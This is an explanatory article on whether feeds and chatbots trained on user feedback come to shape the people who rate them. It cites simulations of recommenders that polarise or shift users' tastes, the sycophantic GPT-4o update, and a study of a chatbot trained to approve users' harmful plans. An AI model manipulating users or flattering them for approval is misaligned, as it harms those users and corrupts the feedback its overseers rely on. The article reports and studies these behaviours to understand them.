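# Does the shaping of evaluators by recommenders and chatbots grow with AI capability?

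## What is the argument from feeds and chatbots to more capable AI?

Recommender systems are programs that choose which posts, videos or products to show a person, as in the feeds of Facebook, YouTube, TikTok and X. Chatbots such as ChatGPT reply to what a person types. Companies adjust feeds using people's clicks and viewing time, and chatbots using people's ratings. A person whose reactions are used this way is an evaluator, whether an ordinary user or a paid rater. Evaluators may pick up new tastes, beliefs or standards from the system they are evaluating, and then click or rate differently. Such a change is evaluator-shaping.

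Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that simple recommenders already shape their users because this brings in more clicks, and that more capable systems would do it far more effectively. Critics reply that the measured effects are small and slow, and that many other things also influence people. The dispute matters beyond social media because developers also use human feedback to judge whether an AI system behaves well, and that feedback becomes less reliable if the system can change the people who give it.

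### How companies tune feeds and chatbots

A social media company may care about advertising revenue, or about whether its users will still be there next year, but neither helps an algorithm decide what to show one person at one moment. Companies therefore rely on engagement. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan defines engagement as any score that depends only on a user's moment-to-moment actions, in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023). Every post in a feed produces this feedback. YouTube ranked videos by the likelihood of a click until 2012, when it switched to expected watch time because clickbait thumbnails had become so common.

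X has published much of its code, so the arithmetic there is unusually visible. When a user opens the feed, the system gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, and a model predicts how likely the user is to react to each one in any of 15 ways, such as liking or replying, according to Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*. The basic score of a post is a weighted sum:

S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

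Each p is the predicted probability of one reaction, and each w is the value X assigns to that reaction. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) gives the weights from the 2023 system as 13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a repost and 0.5 for a like. With those weights, a post with a 2% chance of a reply, a 4% chance of a repost and a 20% chance of a like scores 0.27 + 0.04 + 0.10 = 0.41 from these three reactions. Training improves the predictions, but people at X set the weights. In August 2026, the company published weights that cut the value of a reply to 5.0.

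Companies also tune the feed as a whole to affect more than individual clicks. Another paper from the Knight First Amendment Institute lists session length and the number of return visits per day among the outcomes they try to increase.

A chatbot begins as a language model, which learns to predict the next word in a text. Developers then train it on examples of good replies. Next, they use reinforcement learning, which tries out many behaviours and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the scores come from people's judgments. In *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, Russell (2023) describes how thousands of people rank possible answers for ChatGPT by criteria such as accuracy and politeness, and how the system uses the rankings to learn a general measure of quality, which then guides further training.

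Ordinary users take part as well. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to its GPT‑4o model that added a reward signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Before the launch, OpenAI gave different versions to different groups of users (an A/B test), and those who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because of the users' response, and began to withdraw it within days. The new version was markedly more sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with and flattered users beyond what the facts supported. It also fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. User approval had thus influenced both the training and the decision to launch. The episode doesn't imply that the users had changed, however, since they may have liked flattery all along.

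Unlike a chess program, which cannot alter what counts as checkmate, a feed can influence how its later outputs are scored. Its score depends on the item shown and on the person's current tastes and beliefs, which depend in part on what the feed showed last week. An output can therefore affect the score immediately, through the person's reaction, and again later, by changing their tastes or beliefs.

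### Russell's argument

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell argues that an algorithm that maximises clicks does better by changing users' preferences to make them more predictable than by presenting items they already like. He says people with extreme political views click more predictably, so the algorithm pushes users towards extremes. He counts the resurgence of fascism among the consequences, which he attributes to a few lines of code with some human help. The passage ends: "Now imagine what a really intelligent algorithm would be able to do."

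Predictability increases clicks when it helps a feed choose posts the user will click. If a user wants football on some evenings and politics on others, with no outward sign of which, the feed will often show the wrong one. It can more easily serve a user who only ever wants politics. But a user who reliably ignores every post is also perfectly predictable, and earns the platform nothing. In a later podcast interview for the World Economic Forum, Russell made the broader claim that the algorithm sends people a chain of content that leaves them more susceptible to clicking on whatever comes next.

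In the interview, Russell also says he expects the problem to grow as AI improves. He calls this something like a paradox, in which "the better the AI, the worse the outcome". He says present algorithms don't represent human beings and treat each person as "simply a click history" of perhaps the last 100 or 1,000 items. Future algorithms that include knowledge of human psychology and its weak points could be much more effective.

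Extended from feeds to chatbots, the argument has four premises:

1. Feedback is the target. Developers adjust the system to raise a score that comes from evaluators' clicks, ratings or choices.
2. Some changes in evaluators raise that score.
3. Blind selection finds some of these changes. Blind selection means keeping whatever versions or behaviours score best, by a process that represents neither people nor the reason for the score.
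4. Greater capability finds more of these changes, and stronger ones.

If all four hold, evaluator-shaping grows as AI improves, unless developers change the target or something else holds the effect back.

Developers routinely optimize for feedback, though seldom for that alone. OpenAI, for example, combines user approval with signals for correctness and safety. Premise 2 is also easy to accept in its basic form, since people do pick up hobbies from feeds, but they disagree about how much such changes add to the score. A formal proof shows that blind selection can change people without a model of them, but not how large the effect is. The claim about greater capability extends the argument to future AI. Russell supports it by arguing that if an algorithm with only click histories can change people this much, one that understands them will change them more. This comparison supports the claim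 only to the extent that the simple algorithm does change people.

### Rewarded shaping, incidental shaping and harm

Suppose a feed shows bread-baking videos to someone who has never baked. They take up baking and start clicking on baking videos they would once have skipped. This is rewarded shaping, because the change in the person raises the system's later score, so training can select for whatever caused the change. The same videos may also persuade the person that supermarket bread is not worth eating. That shaping is incidental, because the opinion changes their shopping but not their clicks.

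Neither change has harmed anyone, and the baker may be delighted with both. But shaping can be harmful whether or not it is rewarded. If one video convinced the baker that an unsafe way of preserving vegetables was safe, the shaping would be incidental and possibly dangerous. If the new hobby grew into four hours of videos a night and the baker lost sleep, the shaping would be rewarded and harmful.

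For this reason, a ban on all influence would be a poor remedy. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) points out that users often consent to having their preferences changed. In a 2020 interview with Quanta Magazine, Russell suggested that machines could learn people's meta-preferences, which are preferences about how their preferences may change. For example, someone may welcome a feed that gets them interested in opera but resent one that makes them angrier. The argument from feeds to more capable AI concerns rewarded shaping, whether welcome or unwelcome, because that is the part optimisation can strengthen.

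### Early doubts

In *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, the economist Zach Freitas-Groff (2021) asked whether Russell's effect was happening yet. Freitas-Groff accepted that it must happen in a sufficiently sophisticated system, but found it surprising that present systems would do it. Making people more predictable is hard, Freitas-Groff argued, and any gain from it might be hidden by random noise and by the much larger gain from serving people's existing tastes. Freitas-Groff also distinguished changes in preferences from changes in information. If a feed introduces someone to a new YouTube channel, they will click on the follow-up videos, but they may want the same things as before and just know better where to find them.

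Suppose a user clicks on 10% of the cooking videos in a feed and 4% of the chess videos, but showing them 100 chess videos would turn them into an enthusiast who clicks on 15% of chess videos. Compared with showing only cooking videos, the feed loses 6 clicks during the conversion and then gains 5 per 100 videos, so it breaks even after 120 more. Training on the next click alone therefore favours cooking, while training on a year of clicks favours chess if the conversion works and the user doesn't get bored and leave partway through.

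Noise is the weaker half of the objection, at least on a large platform. Over 1,000 recommendations, chance typically shifts one user's click rate by about one percentage point, enough to hide a gain of a tenth of a point. Averaging over a million users shrinks that error about a thousandfold, which makes the gain easy to detect. The other half, that shaping users' tastes competes with matching the tastes they already have, is harder to dismiss. If better matching raises the click rate by several percentage points and shaping raises it by a tenth of a point, optimisation will mostly go into matching. The objection therefore counts heavily against Russell's account of the present, but it leaves the forecast unsettled because more capable systems may improve at both.

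One participant in the online discussion of Freitas-Groff's question considered a hypothetical case in which extreme political content drew clicks as it does now but left people's views no more predictable. The participant guessed that training would still select this content because it gets clicks straight away. If so, any radicalisation would be incidental, and evidence of users becoming more extreme would not by itself support Russell's mechanism.

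A second exchange took place on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good with limited resources. Ivan Vendrov and Jeremy Nixon had argued there for work on aligning recommender systems with users' values. They listed harm to relationships, reduced cognitive capacity and political radicalisation among the side effects of existing systems. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah went through the four sources for that list. Two were news articles, one seemed to be a study of what users believed about Facebook's algorithm, and one was about phones in general. Shah was not convinced either way about whether recommenders posed a major problem. Vendrov agreed, and an October 2021 note in the post described the evidence of harm as "quite weak and speculative". The post's main argument, that work on recommenders would help with the alignment of more advanced AI, did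 not depend on that evidence.

Shah and Vendrov also disagreed about what recommenders do. Vendrov held that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning, then a small but growing fraction of the total, could produce complex new sequences of actions in pursuit of an objective. Shah thought that most systems trained this way were better described as repeating what had worked before, with possible exceptions among the very largest projects, such as the game-playing program AlphaZero. Shah's description is compatible with premise 3, because blind selection requires only that a system repeat what worked. But it is a reason to doubt that present feeds act strategically, and it suggests that greater capability could add planning.

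Russell's later statements are more guarded than the book. In the World Economic Forum interview, Russell called the available data suggestive but not conclusive, and based the claim on mathematical models. In Senate testimony in July 2023, Russell cited "theoretical analysis and simulations" and blamed the companies' secrecy for the lack of large-scale experiments.

### Four parts of capability

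"Capability" in premise 4 covers several things that can grow separately. For example, a company can give a crude algorithm a longer planning horizon than a sophisticated chatbot.

Strength of optimisation is how thoroughly training and testing search for whatever raises the score. It matters mainly for premise 3. A search that compares more versions on more feedback will find smaller and rarer gains, some of which may come from changes in evaluators. It will also find more of the gains that come from matching people's tastes.

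A system's planning horizon is how far into the future it is trained to raise rewards, and it determines which changes in evaluators count as raising the score (premise 2). Myopic training, which uses only the immediate reward, gives no credit for changing a user so that they click more next month. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, argue that long-horizon training creates a direct incentive to shift users' preferences towards ones that are easier to satisfy. Russell assumes a long horizon when he describes feeds as run by an algorithm that maximises the long-term rate of clicking. The ranking model at X predicts reactions to individual posts, which is closer to the myopic case, but a company that chooses between versions of its feed by counting return visits reintroduces a longer horizon.

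Developers sometimes optimize over a longer horizon for good reasons. OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the withdrawn update, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. That should discourage flattery that users tire of, but it would also reward any lasting change in users that made them easier to satisfy.

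How strongly a system can shape a person depends partly on how much it knows about them, which bears on premise 4. The same video may change one viewer's mind and bore another, and a system with a better model of both viewers can choose what to show each. A click history gives a system limited information for this choice, while a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations may have a user's worries and plans in the user's own words. OpenAI reported that memory had in some cases made the effects of sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad increase.

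Means of influence are the things a system can do to a person, and a system with a wider range of them can produce more changes (premise 2). A conventional feed can only select and order what other people have posted, while a chatbot writes something new for one reader and can answer that reader's objections as they come up. Companies have begun to combine the two technologies. X has built its language model Grok into the code that labels and ranks posts. Bekavac and Mayer quote Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, telling investors that the company is merging language models with the recommendation systems behind Facebook, Instagram, Threads and its advertising.

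## How can a system shape its evaluators without any model of them?

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested premise 3 in three small simulations. The learning programs ("learners") had no model of a person, and the researchers trained them only on immediate results. Some learners still changed their own future inputs in ways that raised their scores.

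### Changing the users and changing their tastes

Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a system's future inputs caused by its own outputs. A program that warns drivers of collisions causes this kind of shift, because its warnings make drivers brake, as intended. If a program learns to predict car crashes from summer data and is then used on snowy roads, its inputs also shift, but the program didn't cause the change.

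A feed can shift its inputs by changing which people use it, which statisticians call covariate shift, or by changing what a given user wants, which they call concept shift. Only concept shift shapes evaluators. Suppose a feed correctly predicts 80% of the clicks of 50 football fans and 40% of the clicks of 50 people with more varied tastes. If 40 of the people with varied tastes get bored and leave, overall accuracy rises from 60% to 73%, though nobody's tastes have changed. So if a platform's users become more predictable or more extreme on average, the cause may be that other users left.

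Krueger and colleagues also distinguish three claims that people often conflate when they say a system has an incentive to manipulate. An incentive is present if the behaviour would raise the system's score. It is revealed to a learner if that learner would pick up the behaviour more often than chance, given enough capacity and training. It is pursued if the learner behaves that way. An incentive that is present but not revealed is hidden.

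The distinction matters for forecasts because two feeds that look the same today could behave differently once they are more powerful. If a feed leaves its users' tastes alone because the incentive to change them is hidden, a more powerful version trained in the same way should leave them alone too. If the incentive is revealed but the feed is too weak or has too little data to act on it, a more powerful version may well change users' tastes.

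### A predictor that gains by guessing badly

The simplest simulation is a guessing game. At each step, a learner guesses two numbers that the game draws at random. Both average zero. The second always has a variance of 1, where variance measures how widely the draws spread around their average. Suppose the first also has a variance of 1, unless the learner's previous guess for the second number was above 0.5, in which case the first is exactly zero.

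Training tries to reduce the loss, which here is the squared error. If a number has an average of zero and a variance of v, guessing c gives an expected squared error of v + c². Guessing zero for both numbers therefore gives an expected loss of:

1 + 1 = 2 per step

Guessing zero for the first number and just over 0.5 for the second eventually gives:

0 + (1 + 0.5²) = 1.25 per step

The trick does worse than honest guessing at first. Its loss on the first step is 2.25, because the first number still varies, but after two steps its total loss is 3.5, against 4 for honest guessing. If the first number normally has a variance of σ², honest guessing has a loss of σ² + 1 per step, so the trick helps only when σ² is above 0.25. The bad guess is like a poor recommendation that makes the user easier to predict later.

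Gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, repeatedly adjusts each guess in the direction that lowers the current loss. For a second guess of c, the expected current loss is 1 + c². Its slope, 2c, is positive whenever c is above zero, so training pushes the guess back towards zero even when it is at 0.51. The calculation leaves out the reduction in loss on the first number, because the learner's previous guess has already fixed that number's variance and the current guess affects only the next step. Ordinary gradient descent passed the test, as expected.

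Population-based training, described in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017), trains many learners in parallel, periodically replaces the worse performers with copies of the better ones, and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. In the version that Krueger and colleagues used, copies of the top 20% replaced the bottom 20%, and the ranking depended only on the loss at the last step before copying. A learner whose second guess happens to be 0.6 has an expected loss of 1.36 at that step, compared with 2 for an honest learner, so it is more likely to be copied.

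Meanwhile, gradient descent slowly lowers the guess. At the basic test's learning rate of 0.001, it takes about 90 steps to bring a guess of 0.6 down to 0.5. Copying every ten steps would give the trick about nine chances to spread in that time. Learners in large populations often failed the test. Failures were more common with frequent copying and with larger populations, which are more likely to contain an unusually high scorer.

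This is a plain case of blind selection, because copying preserves whatever scored well and no part of the process represents the connection between the second guess and the first number.

### A game against one's own last move

The next simulation is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a learner plays against its own previous move. Its reward at each step is:

| | Cooperate now | Defect now |
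|---|---|---|
| Cooperated last time | 0 | ½ |
| Defected last time | −1 | −½ |

Whatever the learner did last time, defecting adds half a point to its reward now and subtracts a full point at the next step. A learner that always cooperates averages 0, while one that always defects averages −½. Krueger and colleagues trained the learners only on immediate reward, so the learners should always defect. Cooperation counts as failure in this test because it means that training has favored an action for its future benefit, which it was not supposed to do.

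Ordinary training passed again, but under population-based training, learners in large populations often cooperated most of the time. They also cooperated when copying took place after every step and used only that step's reward. So copying at intervals, where learners are judged over a longer period than a single step, doesn't fully explain the cooperation.

The remaining explanation is a correlation. A learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated last time, so it is on the better row of the table. Suppose five learners all cooperate and score 0. One switches to defecting and scores ½, so the process copies it over another learner. At the next step the copy scores ½, but the original scores −½ because its own last move was a defection. The copy then replaces the original, and both score −½ at the step after that. The three cooperators still score 0, so they begin to replace the defectors.

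To test the two explanations separately, Krueger and colleagues first replaced the copying with an outer loop that added up rewards over a fixed number of steps. The loop produced cooperation only when it covered more than one step, so a longer time horizon can be enough without the copying.

They then removed the outer loop and used Q-learning, which estimates the average reward for each action and usually picks the action with the higher estimate. The learner ignored future rewards and took a random action 10% of the time. In three of five runs, it cooperated about 80% to 90% of the time. While such a learner is mostly cooperating, its occasional defections earn ½ each, which raises the estimate for defecting until the learner switches to defecting. Repeated defections then earn −½ each, so the estimate falls and the learner goes back to cooperating.

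The Q-learning result is fragile. In a larger set of 30 runs, 10 learners mostly cooperated. The researchers had started every run with cooperation as the previous move and an artificial memory of a bad result from defecting. Without that starting point, the learner always defected. The result shows that giving future rewards zero weight doesn't guarantee myopic behaviour, but it gives little reason to expect non-myopic behaviour often.

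### Context swapping and the simulated news feed

Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called context swapping. It runs one copy of the environment per learner and moves each learner to a different copy at every step. If a learner makes a sacrifice, the benefit goes to whichever learner arrives next. Because population-based training compares learners with one another, helping a rival makes a learner less likely to survive.

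Swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour in the guessing game and the prisoner's dilemma to nearly its level under ordinary training. Cooperation still reached 20% in one of the worst remaining cases, which had ten learners and copying at every step. Swapping also prevented all the Q-learning failures.

The last simulation is a crude news feed with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user arrives, and the feed predicts what they will click and puts one type of article at the top. Two rules then change the users:

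- **Loyalty:** users of that type become more or less likely to return, in proportion to their interest in the top article. The rate is 0.03.
- **Interest:** their interest in that type of article rises by 0.003, and the simulation then rescales all their interests, so the others shrink slightly.

The feed's score is the accuracy of its predictions. The researchers ran 20 trials, each with 20 learners, and compared ordinary training with a version that copied the most accurate learners every ten steps. Copying raised accuracy sooner, but it also made the mix of users and their interests change faster, and the interests changed more in total. After a few hundred steps, typically only one type of user was left.

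Context swapping failed here. Combined with copying, it made little difference to how far or fast the users changed, and without copying it mainly slowed learning. Krueger and colleagues think the method doesn't suit this simulation because the copies of the environment drift apart, so the best behaviour for one set of users may not be best for the next. The same objection applies to real platforms, where groups of users differ from the start.

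The researchers built the influence on users into the simulation. Every article at the top of the feed makes users more interested in its subject, whatever the training method, so users change under ordinary training too. The simulation therefore can't show whether real feeds change people's tastes. It does show that selecting for accuracy can strengthen such influence where it exists. This result depended on the settings, and held when the user types started out roughly equal in number and the mix of users could change faster than their interests.

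The extra shift appeared only among learners with accuracy above 60%. Below that, population-based training caused less shift than ordinary training. Krueger and colleagues infer that only relatively strong learners can exploit the incentive, which would support premise 4. But accuracy also rises when users become easier to predict, so the high accuracy may partly result from the shift. Later simulations with stronger optimisers and language models provide more direct evidence.

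### The limits of myopic training

Myopic training is an attractive safeguard because much of the gain from changing someone comes later. In the guessing game and the prisoner's dilemma, it worked under gradient descent until the researchers added an outer loop. It has other gaps too.

Some influence is rewarded immediately. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of clickbait, which wins a click now but leaves the user disillusioned with the feed. A system that optimizes only for the next step will choose clickbait, while one that optimizes over a longer horizon will not. The disillusionment is incidental shaping, since it lowers the system's later scores, but myopic training doesn't discourage it.

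Lengthening the horizon fixes this problem but can create another. In a second example, a system loses 100 points the first time it shows Bob conspiracy theories, because he dislikes them, and gains 100 each time after that, because he has become a believer. Its total is positive from the third showing on. Carroll and colleagues prove more generally that, in simple settings without chance, a long enough horizon makes it worthwhile to change a person permanently if the change allows a higher average reward than any strategy that leaves the person unchanged.

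It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system looks. In 2016, YouTube chose videos one at a time, by how long it expected the user's session to last. Suppose sessions that begin with a comedy clip last 25 minutes. Sessions that begin with the first episode of a drama usually last 20, because the feed follows the 15-minute episode with something unrelated and the user leaves 5 minutes later. In the few sessions where episode two comes next, users stay another 40 minutes. After one round of retraining, the feed learns to follow episode one with episode two. Sessions that begin with episode one now last 55 minutes, so after another round the feed starts users on the drama. It has learned a two-step plan, although it only compares single videos.

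Carroll and colleagues show that if the predictions are accurate enough, repeated retraining of this kind leads to the same behaviour as reinforcement learning that plans over the whole period. They suggest treating the longest period in a system's metrics as its real horizon. A session metric covers perhaps an hour, which leaves little time to change anyone's tastes, but a metric for whether users are still active months later allows much more time. Real platforms predict imperfectly, face changing conditions and reorder results to add variety. As of 2024, researchers had not yet studied how much these factors weaken the effect in practice.

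Retraining on immediate results behaves differently. *Performative Prediction* (2020) studies models whose predictions change the data they later receive. If D(θ) is the data that results from using model θ, the model's performative risk is its average loss on that data:

PR(θ) = average of loss(z; θ), for z drawn from D(θ)

A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest possible performative risk, and performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces leaves it unchanged. In the guessing game, guessing zero for both numbers is stable, with a loss of 2. A guess just above 0.5 has a lower loss, about 1.25, but isn't stable, because retraining on the data it produces would move it back to zero. Retraining can therefore converge without reaching the lower loss that comes from changing the data.

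Retraining doesn't always settle. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) explains that the standard guarantee requires the data to react only weakly to changes in the model, and that retraining can diverge when the data react too strongly. Even a stable feed may have affected people, because it suits the users it has now, including any whose tastes it has changed.

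### Outer loops on real platforms

Companies also have outer loops, such as A/B tests. Collis reports in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* that platforms such as Facebook run thousands of these tests every day. A test can reward evaluator-shaping only if each user stays on one version long enough to be changed by it, and the score includes what the user does afterwards.

Most tests are probably too short to capture how a system changes its users. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, point out that typical tests last days, but some changes in users take months. At Google, they studied how the quality of search ads affects people's willingness to click on later ads, usually over about three months. That willingness changed fastest at first and then levelled off, roughly along an exponential curve.

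Suppose a change of this shape takes 60 days to get 63% of the way to its final level. During a one-week test, users would show on average only about 6% of the eventual change. If the change would eventually raise viewing by 0.5%, it would add about 0.03% to the test result. That is no larger than the margin of error in most of the recent YouTube tests that Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Self-Evolving Recommendation System*. The margins for the site-wide metric ranged from 0.02 to about 0.05 percentage points.

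Real tests also divide up users differently from the simulated news feed, where each learner had its own copy of the user population. A real platform has one population, and nearly everyone in it gets the winning version once it launches. Any further change in users then affects the scores of all later candidates, so it gives none of them much of an advantage. Reassigning users between tests works somewhat like context swapping.

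But companies can deliberately lengthen the loop. Hohnhold and colleagues showed two groups of users different versions for months and then gave both the same version, so any remaining difference had to come from changes in the users. To track the change as it happened, they compared long-term users of a new version with a group chosen each day who had hardly seen it. Google used the findings to build long-term effects into the scores it used to judge new versions of its ads system. It also cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about 50% over two years.

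So a company has selected for a change in its users, and users got fewer ads. Analysts had identified the change and deliberately put it into the score, so the selection wasn't blind. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) also describes a model that predicts long-term effects from short-term measurements. With a model like this, a test lasting days can reward a change in users that takes months.

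YouTube has automated much of its outer loop. AI agents built on Google's Gemini models propose changes to the recommender, train the new versions and test the most promising ones on live users. The inner loop trains each version on signals from viewing sessions, and the outer loop selects for versions that do best on YouTube's long-term business metrics. This resembles the setup in the simulations, with one difference. YouTube's agents select designs and then train them, whereas population-based training copies trained networks directly.

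The agents run about 100 experiments a week, while engineers working by hand run one to ten. Live results still take days or weeks, so the agents can test more options but not over a longer period. In Krueger and colleagues' tests, searching more options was enough to make failures more common, though the benefit in those tests came after a single step.

This selection is partly guided by hypotheses about users, which the agents form by analysing viewing logs. One such hypothesis is that videos people share also hold viewers for longer. One agent rewrote the recommender's reward to include a signal of whether the user was actively engaging with the site, which raised the site-wide metric by 0.05%. According to Wang and colleagues, engineers supply the initial idea and review the final metrics. But a reviewer cannot tell from a 0.05% gain whether the new version matched people's tastes better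 or changed them.

Other automated systems keep people involved at more points. In *AutoLR* (2026), engineers decide which candidates go to an A/B test and which reach all users. In *MLE Agents* (2026), they control the objectives and live experiments for the search-ranking model. The system in *AgentX* (2026) learns from delayed A/B results, but each candidate must first pass human review. These checks slow the loop and can catch obvious manipulation. To catch a gradual change in taste, reviewers would need something like Google's months-long comparisons.

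Chatbot developers also select between versions. When raters compare single replies, the score reflects only their immediate reaction. Carroll and colleagues note that this training can be seen as myopic. It can still reward flattery that wins immediate approval, as the GPT‑4o episode suggests.

A slower feedback loop may run from one chatbot to the next. If people get used to flattery from one model, they may rate a flattering successor above a blunt one, and the developer may then release the flattering one. This loop would take months, and its effect would be hard to distinguish from a liking for flattery that users already had.

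## Do stronger optimisers shape simulated users more?

In Krueger and colleagues' simulated news feed, population-based training caused extra changes in users only with the more accurate learners. Those learners were small networks, and researchers have since run similar tests with reinforcement learning and language models. In one simulation, planning further ahead moved users much further from their original tastes, but in another it made no clear difference. Few of these tests compare weak and strong systems in any way other than how far ahead they plan, and the designers always decided how easily the simulated users could change.

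### A feed that plans ahead

In their 2022 study of recommender systems, Carroll and colleagues represented a user's tastes and each item of content as directions on a circle. The engagement an item produces is the cosine of the angle between its direction and the user's, so an exact match scores 1, an item 60 degrees away scores 0.5, and an item in the opposite direction scores −1.

At each step the feed shows a mix of items and the user picks one. The chance of picking an item is proportional to:

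(its share of the feed) × e^(β × its engagement)

β measures how reliably users follow their tastes. Suppose half the items in a feed match a user's tastes exactly, which scores 1, and the other half are at right angles to them, which scores 0. The user picks a match 73% of the time when β = 1 and 98% of the time when β = 4. Average engagement therefore rises from 0.73 to 0.98, although the feed is no better.

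The researchers made β depend on users' tastes. β has a peak of 1 at 80 degrees and a higher peak of 4 at 270 degrees. Users start at around 130 degrees, so the most profitable tastes are far from where they begin. This builds Russell's claim about predictable users into the simulation.

After each feed, a simulated user expects the next one to be full of whatever was most common in this one, and tends to shift towards tastes that would make that feed more enjoyable. Each update gives 90% of the weight to the user's current tastes and 10% to the new ones, so a feed that keeps showing one kind of content gradually pulls the user towards it.

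Carroll and colleagues trained a myopic feed and a long-horizon feed that gave each step 99% of the weight of the step before. They also trained a second version of each with a penalty for changing users. The table gives the average total engagement per user, judged by three sets of tastes.

| Engagement judged by | Myopic | Long-horizon | Myopic, penalised | Long-horizon, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
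| Tastes at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Starting tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Tastes a random feed would have produced | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the longer horizon raised engagement by 31%. It also shifted users' tastes into a narrow range far from where they had started. The items users ended up choosing were worth about nothing by their original tastes. The myopic feed shifted tastes in the same direction, but less.

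The two feeds differed only in their horizon, so comparing them isolates one part of capability. But the researchers say they chose a set-up in which reinforcement learning would act on its incentive to manipulate. If β had been the same all round the circle, the feed would have gained nothing by favouring 270 degrees. The result supports premise 4 where such an incentive exists, but doesn't show how common or strong the incentive is among real people.

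### What the "safe shift" penalty costs

Listing every bad way a person could change is hard, so Carroll and colleagues chose two reference points they considered fairly safe and penalised the feed for moving users away from them. One is the user's starting tastes, and the other is the tastes the user would have developed with a random feed, which stands in for having no recommender.

The penalty compares how much engagement the chosen items produce under the user's actual tastes and under the reference tastes. If a feed turns a gardener into a gambling enthusiast, gambling videos get high engagement under the user's new tastes but would have got little under the old ones, so the penalty is large. The penalised feed is trained on the equally weighted sum of the three rows in the table.

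The penalty kept users much closer to both reference points. It also cut the long-horizon feed's engagement by 30%, to below that of the ordinary myopic feed. The paper describes this loss as slight, but a company that counts gains of 0.05% as successes is unlikely to agree. The penalised myopic feed had 17% less engagement than the unpenalised long-horizon feed, a smaller loss, but it let users drift further.

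Welcome changes also count against the feed. For example, someone who discovers baking through a feed has moved away from their starting tastes, and a random feed might never have led them to baking.

A company would also need to predict how its users' tastes would change, since it can't observe tastes directly. The researchers trained a model to do this on 7,500 simulated histories, each ten choices long. Feeds trained with the penalty on this model did almost as well as those trained on the true simulated users, with a combined score of 15.52 against 16.05. But the model overestimated the combined score of the unpenalised long-horizon feed, putting it at 7.17 when the true score was 3.36. It still ranked the feeds correctly, though a company relying on it would have underestimated the damage from the worse one.

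Choosing a better target doesn't fully solve the problem either. Carroll and colleagues (2024) compared eight ways to score a system when the person's preferences can change. Scoring everything by the person's starting preferences can harm them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek longs to be a poet but would hate being one. A system scored by his starting preferences pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, although he is miserable.

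The strictest of the eight targets allows only influence that every possible version of the person would prefer to the system doing nothing. In the earlier example of Bob and the conspiracy theories, the system could then only do nothing. Each of the eight targets either allowed unwanted influence or was too cautious to be practical. These results describe the best possible behaviour under each target, so real systems should match them more closely as optimisers improve.

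### Polarising users to win later clicks

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) simulates a feed that picks 30 political articles in a row for one user. Each comes from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user starts by clicking on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of the others. Articles from the opposing side make left-wing and right-wing users more likely to click on articles from their own side. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule on studies in which seeing opposing views increased polarisation. They capped the chance of a click at 75%.

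They trained the feed with Q-learning, this time giving weight to future clicks. With left-wing and right-wing users, it learned a strategy with three rough stages:

- In the first quarter of the session, it worked out which side the user was on.
- In the second quarter, it showed mostly articles from the opposing side, which got few clicks.
- In the second half, it showed articles from the user's own side, which the user now clicked on more often.

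The feed also used this strategy on users who were not part of its training. Opposing articles had no effect on the centrist user, so the feed gave that user centrist articles instead.

The strategy gets more clicks only if users polarise easily enough. Thirty left-wing articles would get 12 clicks from the strong left user. If five right-wing articles raised the chance of a left-wing click to the 75% cap, the feed would get half a click from those five and 18.75 from the other 25, for a total of 19.25. If they raised the chance only to 45%, the total would be 11.75, so the feed would get more clicks by showing only left-wing articles.

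The researchers also tested a crude rule that recommended at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with whichever source had done best. It earned a similar number of clicks. Kasirzadeh and Evans find the result more worrying for this reason, because training produced manipulation even though a safer strategy earned about as many clicks. The similar totals could equally mean that manipulation gained the feed very few extra clicks. We can't tell from this comparison, because the random stage showed each user about three opposing articles and so polarised them a little too.

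The researchers chose a simple form of Q-learning because it is guaranteed to find the best strategy in a problem this small. The neural-network version used on large platforms might learn a harmless strategy even when manipulation would bring more reward. If so, stronger optimisation would make manipulation more likely, in line with premise 4, but the researchers didn't train a weaker system to test this.

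### Chatbots trained on simulated thumbs-up

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes the most detailed test with chatbots. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated its replies from 1 to 10. After each round, the researchers counted the top-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, then trained the model to give more replies like the first group and fewer like the second. They repeated this until the ratings levelled off.

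They used four settings:

- **Therapy talk:** the user wants to do something harmful, such as gamble or drink, and gives high ratings to a chatbot that approves.
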